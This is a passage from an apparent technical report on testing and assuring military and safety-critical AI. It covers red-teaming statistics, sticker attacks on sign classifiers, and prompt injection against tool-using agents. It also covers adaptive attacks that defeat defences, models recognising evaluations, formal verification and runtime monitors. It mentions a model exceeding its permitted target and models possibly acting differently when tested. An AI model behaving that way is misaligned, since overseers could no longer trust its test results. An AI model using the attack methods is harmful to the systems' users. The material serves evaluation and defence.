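Levy and Perl exclude deliberate attacks from the certificate, and any method based on random sampling has the same limitation. An enemy who finds one image that makes the network fail can present it every time, even if it would rarely come up by chance.

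## Adversarial testing and red-teaming

A red team is a group of people who play the adversary. Armies used red teams to challenge their own plans, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) describes how the practice spread to cybersecurity and then to AI. A 2023 US executive order defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in ..." (quoted in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, 2025). A statistical tester counts failures on typical inputs, whereas a red team looks for failures wherever it can find them.

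### Searching instead of sampling

Suppose a drone's image classifier badly misclassifies one image in ten million. A tester who draws 10,000 images at random has a one in a thousand chance of seeing such an error. A red team with access to the weights can calculate which small changes to an image push the scores towards a wrong answer, and may find a failure quickly, as DeepXplore did.

The red team has then proved that the failure exists, but the failure rate in ordinary use is still one in ten million. What changes is the risk from an enemy who knows about it:

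overall failure rate = a × s + (1 − a) × p

If a system fails in one of every thousand ordinary encounters, and an enemy has an attack that makes it fail 85% of the time, using that attack in 1% of encounters raises the overall failure rate almost tenfold, to 0.95%. Using it in half of them raises the rate to 43%. A red team can estimate how often the attack works, but no test can measure how often it will be used, because the enemy decides that and will probably use it more often if it works.

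A red-team search that finds nothing is harder to interpret than one that finds a flaw. Suppose an assessor thinks a system has a 50% chance of containing a serious flaw. If the red team would find such a flaw 20% of the time, finding nothing lowers the assessor's estimate only to 44%. If the team would find it 90% of the time, the estimate falls to 9%. Readers of a report that contains only "no serious flaws found" can't tell which case applies.

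One way to estimate a team's ability to find flaws is to plant known flaws and count how many it finds. Another is to have two teams search separately. If the first finds 40 flaws, the second finds 30, and 12 are on both lists, the second team found 30% of the first team's flaws. If it also found 30% of all flaws, there are about 100, of which the two teams together have found 58. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will find the easy flaws.

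Few red teams report anything like this. *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that current methods lack a standard definition of success. A report should at least give the hours spent, the tools used, and the team's skills and access to the system. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) classifies past exercises by the number of participants, whether they worked alone or in teams, and whether they were expert red-teamers, subject specialists or crowdworkers.

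### The steps of an exercise

A red team first decides what the imagined enemy knows and wants. For a drone that looks for military vehicles, the enemy might know only what anyone can see from the ground, or it might have captured a drone and copied its model's weights. It might want to hide a tank, or to make a bus look like one. These call for different tests, and a drone can do well in one and badly in another.

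The team then chooses what to attack, such as the camera, the classifier or the radio link, and searches for failures. When it finds one, it repeats the attack to check that the failure wasn't a fluke and records the conditions under which the attack works. It rates the failure's severity by its effect on the whole system. A classifier error that a second sensor always catches matters less than a rarer one that leads to a strike on a bus.

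Finally, the developers fix the flaw and the team tests again. Repeating the original attack shows only whether the fix stops that attack, and a developer can pass by blocking one pattern of paint without fixing the underlying weakness. The team therefore also needs to try new attacks on the same weakness and rerun the ordinary tests in case the fix has damaged something else.

### Physical attacks on image classifiers

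Unlike an attack on a stored image, which can change any pixel, an attack on a camera in the field has to work despite the effects of printing, distance, changing light and a moving viewpoint.

Eykholt and colleagues tested whether stickers on a real road sign could make a neural network misclassify it in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017). They trained a network to classify American road signs, used its weights to design a pattern of black and white stickers, and put the stickers on a stop sign. They photographed the sign from a range of distances and angles, then filmed it from a moving car. The network classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in every photograph and in 84.8% of the video frames they checked.

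In Eykholt and colleagues' experiment, the car only carried the camera and the network only had to label signs, although the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA, 2019) described a stop sign misread in this way as an attack on a self-driving car. A real vehicle also needs a detector to find the sign in the whole scene. *Standard Detectors Aren't (Currently) Fooled by Physical Adversarial Stop Signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) reports that the altered signs fooled neither of the two widely used detectors tested.

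An earlier design had failed to fool object detectors. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), Eykholt and colleagues designed new posters and stickers to hide a stop sign from a detector called YOLOv2. Outdoors, the detector missed the sign in 72.5% of video frames with the poster and 63.5% with the stickers. The earlier failure was therefore little evidence of how secure detectors were against an attacker willing to design a new attack.

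These percentages show that an attack can work often enough to defeat a system that waits for several images. A warning system that needed six correct images out of 12, as in Pai's No Entry example, would probably miss a sign that its network misread 84.8% of the time. The percentages are not failure rates for cars, because they apply to a few patterns and networks, and successive video frames are far from independent.

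Combining sensors makes attacks harder, since stickers meant to fool a camera hardly change the shape a laser scanner measures. Military systems also use infrared cameras, which an enemy might try to mislead with camouflage or heated decoys.

### Language models that advise people

A language model that supports decisions, for example by summarising intelligence reports or answering a medic's questions, can leave out an important fact or invent one even when no enemy interferes. An enemy can also plant instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an intercepted message, in an attack called prompt injection.

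The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office tried crowdsourced testing of AI for two medical uses, summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice through a chatbot. According to OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*, more than 200 people, including military clinicians and healthcare analysts, compared three language models. The nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran the exercise, which followed one in spring 2024 that paid participants a bounty. Clinicians are sensible testers because a security expert might not notice that a fluent summary omitted a drug allergy.

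Participants reported over 800 findings, about four each. The Pentagon called these "potential" vulnerabilities and biases, according to Defense One's *800-plus 'potential vulnerabilities and biases' may afflict AI-infused medical services* (2025). To turn the total into a failure rate, an assessor would need to know the number of attempts, remove duplicates and confirm the remaining findings. Even then, the rate would apply only to people trying to cause failures. Fox's *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets* reports that the Pentagon planned to build test datasets. These may stay useful longer than the findings, since developers can run the same questions on each new model.

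A much larger public competition did record the number of attempts. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), Zou and colleagues invited participants to attack 22 AI agents, language models that can use tools, in 44 realistic scenarios. The participants made 1.8 million attempts to inject instructions, and over 60,000 of them, about one in 30, made an agent break its rules. An attacker can try repeatedly, and if each attempt independently had a one in 30 chance, 100 attempts would succeed at least once 97% of the time. In the competition, nearly all the agents broke most of the rules tested within 10 to 100 attempts.

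SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a recent round of finding and fixing weaknesses. SecureBio, an independent biosecurity group, received OpenAI's model on October 26, three weeks before its release. It tested versions with the same underlying model but different safeguards, including one with no biological safeguards. This let the testers see what each safeguard blocked.

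With the separate filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. Users would not have seen this, because every version with the full safeguards refused throughout. But those refusals depended almost entirely on the filters, so bypassing them would have exposed the weakness. SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on October 30, received updated versions on November 6, and delivered its final report on November 13. With the filters off, the updated version refused every request in the same test. This is good evidence that the weakness was fixed for those requests, but weaker evidence about other kinds of requests.

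### When an attack works only some of the time

A language model that picks words at random may resist an attack once and fail the next time. Engineers can fix the random seed to reproduce a failure and study it. To estimate how often the attack works, they have to repeat it with different seeds and report a confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true rate in, say, 95% of such experiments.

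If an attack works in three of 20 runs, the measured success rate is 15%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 38%. With 30 successes in 200 runs, the interval narrows to between 10% and 21%. If a fix reduces the success rate from 15% to 5%, there is still a 36% chance that the attack will fail every time in a 20-run retest, and the team may wrongly conclude that the flaw is gone.

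OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of an earlier model, reports such a result. OpenAI tested whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its permitted target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in the released product, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. The improvement is large, but the true rate could still be above 0%, and how far above depends on the number of trials. If there were 20 trials, it could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence.

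Repeated runs of one prompt are correlated. If a team runs 100 prompts ten times each, and the correlation between results from the same prompt is 0.5, the 1,000 runs are equivalent to only about 182 independent ones. The repeats still help find prompts that fail only occasionally.

### Defences and attackers who adapt

A real attacker who learns about a filter will look for an attack it doesn't stop. A developer who collects a thousand known attacks, builds a filter that stops them all, and reports an attack success rate of zero has not tested for this.

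In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 language model defences against attacks adapted to each one. In the original tests, which used old attacks, the reported attack success rate was near zero for most of the defences. The adapted attacks, developed using automated searches and human red-teamers, got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

A fair test gives the red team a full description of the defence and enough time to work on it, even when the design is secret, because an enemy can learn the same details from a captured drone. Even so, the result shows only how the defence held up against that team. Only a mathematical proof that no disturbance up to a stated size changes an output would cover every attacker, and it would not apply to larger disturbances.

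In 2019, DARPA announced a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). Existing defences tended to work only against particular attacks, and GARD aimed to find ones that worked against broad categories of attack. It also aimed to improve how defences are tested. DARPA (2021) describes Armory, a testbed in which researchers can run a defence against known attacks, alter the scenario and repeat the evaluation.

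DARPA's *GARD* lists the programme's other products, including a library of attack and defence tools, a dataset for studying how printed patches affect object detectors in the real world, and a set of "test dummies" (simple examples of common defences). The list gives no success rate for any defence. GARD was due to end in fiscal 2024, and DARPA official Matt Turek told DefenseScoop (2024) that the programme had built state-of-the-art defences and passed some of its tools to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. The tools make tests easier to repeat and compare, but the library tests defences only against known attacks.

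### Attacking the whole system

Other parts of a weapon may be easier to attack than its classifier. Majumdar and colleagues criticise AI red-teaming for concentrating on flaws in single models and neglecting how models, users and surroundings interact. In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Nathaniel Bastian, an army officer who manages DARPA's newer programme, says an enemy could also manipulate the surroundings, the sensors or the data links.

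DARPA's programme Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) aims to build an exemplary red team for military AI. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) explains that researchers have mostly demonstrated attacks in laboratories, with full control of the data and access to the model's inner workings, so the results may not carry over to a battlefield. SABER's team will combine physical tricks, attacks on the model, hacking and electronic warfare. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the team will receive varying amounts of information about each system, to show how much difference access makes.

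Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, sets out two nine-month exercises with four experiments each. In the first, the red team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle, and in the second, to make a drone fail its mission. The programme scores the red team's effectiveness as:

R = 1 ÷ (θ₁P + θ₂T + θ₃C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack, on a normalised scale, and the three weights θ add up to 1. The targets are to raise R 10% above its starting value in the second experiment, 20% in the third and 40% in the fourth.

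Suppose an attack halves the vehicle's average speed, so that P is 0.5. With weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and both T and C at 0.6, R is 1.82. If the team later achieves the same effect with T and C at 0.4, R rises by 22% to 2.22, which meets the 20% target for the third experiment even though the attack does no more damage. This is a reasonable way to score a red team, since cheap and quick attacks are more threatening. But an authority deciding whether to approve the vehicle would need P, T and C separately, along with the conditions of each trial.

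DARPA has published these targets but no results yet. In February 2026 it awarded BAE Systems a $3.9 million SABER contract, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). DARPA's *SABER* still describes the security risks of AI on the battlefield as largely unknown.

### Models that recognise tests

All these methods assume that a system behaves the same way under test as in use. Some current models show signs of recognising when they are being tested, which AI developers call evaluation awareness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and advises readers to weigh that absence alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

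A model that recognises a test may not behave differently, but an assessor can no longer assume that it won't. If a model recognises 90% of its tests and always behaves well in those, only 300 of 3,000 passed tests provide evidence about its behaviour in service. Those 300 support a claim that the failure rate is at most one in a hundred, whereas all 3,000 would have supported one in a thousand. If the model recognises every test, more tests of the same kind provide no further evidence.

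Conventional software can also behave differently when it is being tested. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Programmers had written that check, so an inspector with the source code could have found it. But if a language model learns to tell tests from real work, an inspector has no corresponding line of code to look for.

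One remedy is to make tests harder to distinguish from real work. OpenAI has tried to forecast misbehaviour by simulating deployment using its staff's traffic to Codex, its coding agent. Testers of a model meant to advise commanders in a war would have no comparable record of everyday use on which to base a simulation.

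## Proving properties of a neural network

A red team that finds no failures may have searched in the wrong places. A mathematical proof can rule out failures for every input in a stated region, including inputs that no tester or attacker has tried. It has this form:

for every input x in region R, the output f(x) has property P

An engineer chooses a set of inputs, R, and a property, P, that the network's output should have for every input in R. For a network that helps aircraft avoid collisions, R could be all encounters in which another aircraft is within a mile and approaching head-on, and P could be that the network advises a turn. R contains infinitely many inputs, so testing could never cover them all. A program called a verifier looks for a counterexample, which is an input in R whose output lacks P. The verifier may find one, prove that none exists, or run out of time.

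### A proof for two neurons

The two-neuron network that illustrated coverage earlier is small enough to work through by hand:

A = max(0, x − y)

B = max(0, x + y − 1)

output = A + B

Suppose x and y can each be anything from 0 to 1, and an engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1.2.

The quickest method is to work out the range of each quantity in turn. The difference x − y lies between −1 and 1, so A lies between 0 and 1. B has the same range, so the output lies between 0 and 2. These interval bounds are correct but too loose to prove the property, because the calculation treats A and B as unrelated. A reaches 1 only when y is 0, and B only when y is 1, so they can't both reach 1. In a deep network, the bounds get looser with each layer.

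Splitting into cases gives the exact answer. If both neurons are off, the output is 0. If only A is on, it is x − y. If only B is on, it is x + y − 1. If both are on, it is 2x − 1. The output never exceeds 1 in any of these cases, so the property holds. But the number of cases can double with each neuron, so checking them all is infeasible for a network with 300 neurons.

Practical verifiers combine the two ideas, starting with a better kind of bound. If a neuron's sum z lies between −1 and 1, then max(0, z) is never more than (z + 1) ÷ 2. Applying this to both neurons gives:

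output ≤ (x − y + 1) ÷ 2 + (x + y) ÷ 2 = x + 0.5 ≤ 1.5

The bound has improved from 2 to 1.5 because y cancels out, but 1.5 is still more than 1.2. The verifier now splits on A alone. With A off, the output is at most (x + y) ÷ 2, which is at most 1, so the verifier doesn't need to split on B. With A on, the bound is still 1.5, so the verifier splits on B as well and finds that the output is at most 1 either way. This method, called branch and bound, needed three cases here instead of four, and in a large network it can avoid nearly all the cases.

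### Collision avoidance as a test case

The best-known subject for these methods is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. It is part of the ACAS X family, which is meant to replace the system airliners carry today. Its designers modelled encounters between aircraft mathematically and calculated a score for each possible advisory in each situation. In flight, the system looks up the scores for the current situation and issues the advisory with the best one.

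*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), a study from the German Aerospace Center, puts the raw data for the resulting table at hundreds of gigabytes. Even after engineers thinned out the table for horizontal manoeuvres by a factor of about 180, it took up more than 2 GB, while a current flight management computer may have 512 MB of memory.

Researchers therefore trained networks to reproduce the table. An early prototype used 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU neurons. Each network has five inputs that describe the encounter and five outputs that score the possible advisories: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict", which means the aircraft can stay on course.

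Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) presented Reluplex, a verifier that could handle networks of this size. Earlier specialised tools had managed only 10 to 20 neurons in a single layer. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities. It represents each neuron by two variables, one for the sum before the ReLU rule is applied and one for the result, and at first lets their values violate the rule. It then corrects violations one at a time, splitting a neuron into its on and off cases only when necessary. Any solution that satisfies all the constraints is a counterexample to the property, and the property is proved if every case ends in a contradiction.

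Katz and colleagues also showed that the problem is NP-complete, so the running time of every known method grows exponentially in the worst case. In practice, Reluplex could ignore many of the neurons.

Researchers examined ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks. One is that a network always advises "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away. Another is that it never gives that advice if the other aircraft is close and on a collision course. To make such properties provable, an engineer has to define "far enough" and "close" with numbers.

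Checking four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each requires 186 checks. These originally took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three verifiers solved all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per check. They proved the property in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47. A counterexample is a specific encounter, so engineers can examine it and decide whether to correct the network or the property.

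### Faster verifiers and larger networks

Those 186 checks are part of an annual contest that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The main track had 3,373 checks. A verifier earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It uses branch and bound with linear bounds like those in the two-neuron example, and runs them on a GPU. Its results varied widely between tasks:

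| Task | Weights per network | Checks | Proved | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu advisories | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Settings for a power grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | 69 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Photographs, large classifier (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Photographs, small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |

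The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved every check on the largest network, an image classifier, but failed on more than a third of those for transformers about 2,000 times smaller. Difficulty also depends on the type of network and the size of the region being checked. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the checks on the classifier ranged from changing a single pixel to changing every pixel. The transformer checks were also harder by design, because the organisers of that task had removed those that a simple method could prove.

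Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it then tends to be less accurate. Ladner and colleagues report on a classifier of small photographs that is right 84% of the time. For 66% of the photographs, α,β-CROWN proved that the classifier would still give the correct label if every pixel changed by up to two brightness steps (out of 255). A network trained to withstand eight steps was right 57% of the time, and the proof succeeded for 35% of the photographs. Good ordinary classifiers get more than 95% of the same photographs right.

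Randomised smoothing works on much larger networks, at the price of certainty. The developer adds random noise to an image many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and takes the most common answer. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the network gives one label with probability p, which must be above one half, then that label remains the most common for any disturbance smaller than:

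radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point, measured in standard deviations from the mean, below which a fraction p of a bell curve lies. The size of a disturbance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the pixel values. For pixel values from 0 to 1, σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.58.

The developer can estimate p without knowing the network's structure. About 690 noisy copies that all get the same label support p = 0.99 at 99.9% confidence. But the guarantee applies to the majority answer across noisy copies, so the flight computer would have to run the network hundreds of times for each image. The radius of 0.58 is also small. A disturbance of that size, spread evenly over the 36 million numbers in a 12-megapixel colour image, changes each number by about a fortieth of one brightness step.

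### Can an assessor trust the verifier?

Verifiers are programs, and they have bugs. Eight of the 13 verifiers in the 2026 competition gave at least one wrong answer or reported a counterexample without supplying a valid one. One tool did so 955 times, partly because of a last-minute bug, and even α,β-CROWN did so once.

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim that no counterexample exists is much harder to check. On the transformer task, a verifier called ACT reported 200 proofs out of 200, while the overall winner reported 123. ACT may be right, but Kaulen and colleagues warn that this task may not expose faulty verifiers, because its designers had removed most of the cases with known counterexamples. A program that answered "proved" every time would score very well. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other tasks.

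Many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but a computer rounds at every step, so a counterexample very close to the limit can appear or disappear when the hardware changes. To obtain a certificate, the developer would need to leave a margin for rounding or use a verifier that accounts for the flight computer's arithmetic.

A better solution, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal, is for verifiers to produce a proof that a separate program can check. An authority would then have to trust only the checker, which can be much simpler than the verifier.

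### Correcting a network with a small table

Proving all ten ACAS Xu properties would still leave much of the original table unchecked. A network could satisfy every property and still advise a left turn where the table advises a right turn, if none of the properties covers that encounter.

Christensen and colleagues aim for agreement with the entire table. Their August 2026 study examines a design called a Safety Net, which engineers build and use in four steps:

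1. Train small networks on the complete table.
2. Run the networks on every entry and compare the answers.
3. Save the entries that the networks get wrong in a second, smaller table.
4. In flight, look in the smaller table first, and use a network only if the situation is not there.

They applied the design to two simplified, open-source systems based on early ACAS X prototypes. One advises turns and the other advises climbs and descents. Sizes are in mebibytes (MiB), each about a million bytes:

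| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Entries in the full table | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Entries the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the correction table | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues compare these totals with the minimum of 4,096 MiB that a table-based version of ACAS X would need. The two Safety Nets are about 860 and 18 times smaller, and both would fit in current flight computers.

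The comparison is too favorable to the Safety Nets, because the 4,096 MiB system covers far more situations than the two simplified ones. One byte can record the correct advisory for each situation, so a plain list would take about 2 MiB for turns and 35 MiB for climbs and descents, less than the Safety Nets that replace it. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would shrink the larger Safety Net to about 20 MiB, somewhat smaller than the plain list.

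Compression matters more at full scale, but the result there is uncertain. Christensen and colleagues estimate that each network in the full ACAS Xu would have to cover about 1.2 billion situations. If the networks still got 99.65% right, each would leave about 4.2 million exceptions. With 40 networks and 13 bytes per exception, the corrections alone would fill more than 2 GB. The researchers present their work as a demonstration of the method, not as an estimate of the size of a real system.

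The case for certification is stronger than the case for compression. Testing a network on its training data is normally a serious mistake, but here those data include every entry in the table, so there are no unseen entries on which it could do worse. A poor network makes the correction table larger but does not make the combined system less accurate. The study argues that this meets several of EASA's objectives for learning assurance without relying on a statistical bound.

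This guarantee holds only at the points listed in the table. A real encounter almost always falls between them, so the system rounds it to the nearest point. The table for turns lists 41 bearings around a full circle, about one every nine degrees. For an aircraft 56,000 feet away, rounding the bearing can shift the position the system uses by up to about 4,400 feet sideways. The original tables handle this by interpolating (blending the scores of neighbouring points), but the new Safety Nets do not. Checking every point does not show whether the advisory for the nearest point is right for the actual encounter.

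A 2021 version of the design did cover the space between points. Its developers divided a restricted set of encounters, with fixed speeds, into 304,000 boxes and tried to prove that every advisory the network could give within each box was consistent with the table. They used fast bound propagation first, then Reluplex and another exact solver for the boxes still undecided. They added any box without a proof to the correction table. This gives a stronger guarantee than checking points but takes more work. The 2026 study leaves combining it with the newer design to future research.

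### Why a camera is different

A Safety Net is possible only because the table already gives the correct answer for every entry. Engineers can check the network against every entry and copy the table's answer wherever the network differs. If the table contains a bad advisory, the Safety Net will reproduce it.

Networks that predict settings for a power grid have no such table of answers, but engineers can still write down many of the rules a good answer must satisfy. The power flowing into and out of each junction must balance, and no line may carry more than its limit. The competition's power-grid task checks how badly a network can violate rules like these when demand varies within a stated range.

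No comparable rule exists for recognising a runway or a pedestrian in a camera image. Listing the right answer for every image is also impossible. Even if each pixel is either black or white, there are 2⁷⁸⁴ (about 10²³⁶) possible images of 28 by 28 pixels.

Most of the competition's image tasks therefore check a substitute property. A person labels one image, and the verifier tries to prove that the network gives the same label to every image that differs from it by no more than ε in any pixel. Such a proof is useful protection against noise and small attacks, but it relies on the person's label being right. A proof about one runway image also does not cover the same runway in snow, or a different runway, because those images differ by far more than ε.

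Some researchers choose regions that are closer to real changes in a scene. In one task, the region contains the views from a camera as it moves, and α,β-CROWN solved 99 of 100 checks. But the movements were tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre.

Another task uses a second network to draw the images from the distance to a vehicle ahead and four numbers that stand for everything else in the scene. The verifier checks whether the network under test estimates the distance correctly for every picture drawn from a range of these inputs. Because the distance is an input, the correct answer for each picture is defined exactly. But the proof covers only pictures that the second network can draw, and someone still has to show that those pictures resemble what a real camera would record.

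### When AI writes the proofs

Proofs about ordinary software have been rare because they required so much expert work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. That is changing quickly. In late 2025, *Can we secure AI with formal methods* reported on language models writing verified code in two programming languages designed for proofs. They succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny but only 27% in Lean. On the narrower task of verification, their success rate in Dafny had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

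In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expects AI to make such proofs cheap enough for developers to verify much more software. A language model's mistakes in writing a proof matter little, because a small, separately verified checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again.

AI can also help build neural-network verifiers. Two people at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 competition, in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It solved 3,108 of the 3,373 checks and gave no wrong answers.

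As proofs become easier to produce, the lack of a formal specification increasingly separates learned perception from ordinary software. A memory error has an exact definition that applies to almost any program, so a developer can ask for a proof that a program has none without specifying the program's whole task. A developer could also ask for a proof that the program running a runway detector correctly performs every multiplication and addition in the network's description. That would be valuable evidence about the program, but it would not show that the network can detect runways, because the same proof would hold if the network's weights were random.

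## Containing a learned component with a simpler monitor

In runtime assurance, a learned controller flies the aircraft while a separate, simpler runtime monitor checks its commands and can override them. The monitor only has to keep the aircraft within stated limits. An engineer can easily write a formal rule for staying above 1,000 feet, although nobody has one for recognising a runway. Engineers can therefore write the monitor as conventional software and certify it by conventional methods.

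The best-known version, the Simplex architecture, pairs the learned controller with a simple backup controller that engineers have already verified. In an aircraft, a switch gives control to the backup when the monitor predicts that the aircraft will leave the safe region. In 2017 the standards organisation ASTM International published F3269, a standard practice for such designs in unmanned aircraft. A 2021 revision extended it to aircraft in general. The monitor, switch and backup must meet the safety requirements, so the learned controller does not need the same level of evidence.

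American F-16s have carried a monitor of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), since 2014, though it monitors a human pilot instead of a learned controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how it saved a student pilot in May 2016. The student passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g (nine times the force of gravity), and the jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

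A more complex controller does not make the monitor harder to verify, and developers can change the controller without verifying the monitor again. Hobbs and colleagues nevertheless say that runtime assurance should add to confidence in the controller, not replace it.

### Where to put the boundary

A monitor that waits until the aircraft reaches a limit will act too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles an hour, two feet from a wall, which has not hit anything yet but which no driver could stop in time. The safe region contains only states from which the backup can still keep the vehicle within its limits.

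Suppose a drone must stay above 1,000 feet and is descending at v feet per second. The backup takes t seconds to take effect and then slows the descent by a feet per second every second. If the altimeter may read up to e feet too high, the monitor must act no lower than:

boundary = 1,000 + v × t + v² ÷ 2a + e

An aircraft descending at 200 feet per second loses 100 feet during a half-second delay and another 200 feet while pulling up at 100 feet per second squared (about 3 g). Adding these losses and an altimeter error of 50 feet to the minimum altitude of 1,000 feet puts the boundary at 1,350 feet.

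An error in the measured speed affects two of these terms. If the drone is really descending at 220 feet per second, it will lose 352 feet instead of 300 before levelling out. The extra 52 feet would use up the whole allowance for altimeter error, so the engineer needs a separate allowance for speed error.

### One control cycle

*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) expresses the Simplex rule as a choice that the software makes in every cycle:

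command = proposed command, if the predicted next state is safe

command = backup command, otherwise

If the drone's software runs ten times a second, the decisive cycle goes as follows:

1. The sensors report an altitude of 1,360 feet and a descent of 200 feet per second.
2. The learned controller proposes to keep descending.
3. The monitor calculates that the drone would be at 1,340 feet by the next cycle, which is below the boundary.
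4. The switch blocks the proposal and sends the backup's command to pull up.
5. The drone loses 100 feet before the pull-up takes effect and 200 feet during it, so it levels out at 1,060 feet, or at 1,010 if the altimeter was reading 50 feet too high.

One cycle earlier, at 1,380 feet, the predicted altitude was 1,360, and the controller's command went through unchanged.

The designer must also decide when to hand control back. If the monitor releases the drone as soon as it is safe, the learned controller may dive again at once, and control will switch rapidly back and forth between them. Auto GCAS holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

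A gentler design blends the two commands. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, used this formula:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

The weight λ is close to 0 when the aircraft is well inside the safe region and rises to 1 at the edge. The team tested the system in September 2024 on the X-62A, an F-16 that the US Air Force has rebuilt for experiments. Over five flights and 14 test scenarios, a human pilot tried to break the limits. The aircraft stayed between its 18,700-foot floor and 22,700-foot ceiling, though it bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing towards a limit.

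Singletary and colleagues report complete success, but the load on the aircraft exceeded its 4 g limit by fractions of a g. The monitor kept its commands within the limit, but the real controls overshot them because they behave in a more complicated way than the monitor's model, which treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind. The overshoots were harmless, and a wider margin would prevent them, but they show that a mathematical guarantee about a monitor applies only to its model of the aircraft.

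### Multiplying the failure rates

Suppose a learned controller reaches the boundary once in 100 hours, and the monitor and backup together fail once in every ten million times they are needed. If the failures are independent:

uncontained events per hour = 1/100 × 1/10,000,000 = 1/1,000,000,000

The limit for a catastrophic failure condition in an airliner is about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, and the learned controller contributes very little to meeting it. The controller only has to reach the monitor's boundary no more than about once per 100 hours, and about 300 hours without reaching it would support that claim at 95% confidence.

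The monitor's share is much harder to support, because doing so would take 30 million demands without a failure. A simulator might run that many for a monitor that reads only a few numbers, such as altitude and speed, and engineers can also review its code and prove properties of it. But an assessor who followed the British nuclear guidelines could assume no better than one failure in 10,000 demands. That would mean one uncontained event in a million hours, a thousand times too many. To meet the target, the learned controller would have to reach the boundary no more than once in 100,000 hours.

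The monitor's failure rate must also reflect the situations that the controller creates. If one in a thousand approaches to the boundary involves a violent spin, and the backup fails in one in a hundred of those spins, they alone give the monitor a failure rate of one in 100,000 approaches. A test that started every recovery from steady flight would miss these failures.

A shared sensor does the most damage to the calculation. Suppose the controller and the monitor use the same altimeter, and once in 100,000 hours it reads far too high without anyone noticing. The controller then descends too low, and the monitor calculates from the same wrong altitude that all is well. If every such fault leads to a violation, the total becomes:

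1/100,000 + 1/1,000,000,000 ≈ 1/100,000 per hour

That is ten thousand times the limit, however good the monitor's software is. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) studies the hazards of a planned test in which a neural network would fly an aircraft in formation with another. It lists loss of GPS and loss of sensing among the possible causes of both a collision and the aircraft leaving its permitted airspace.

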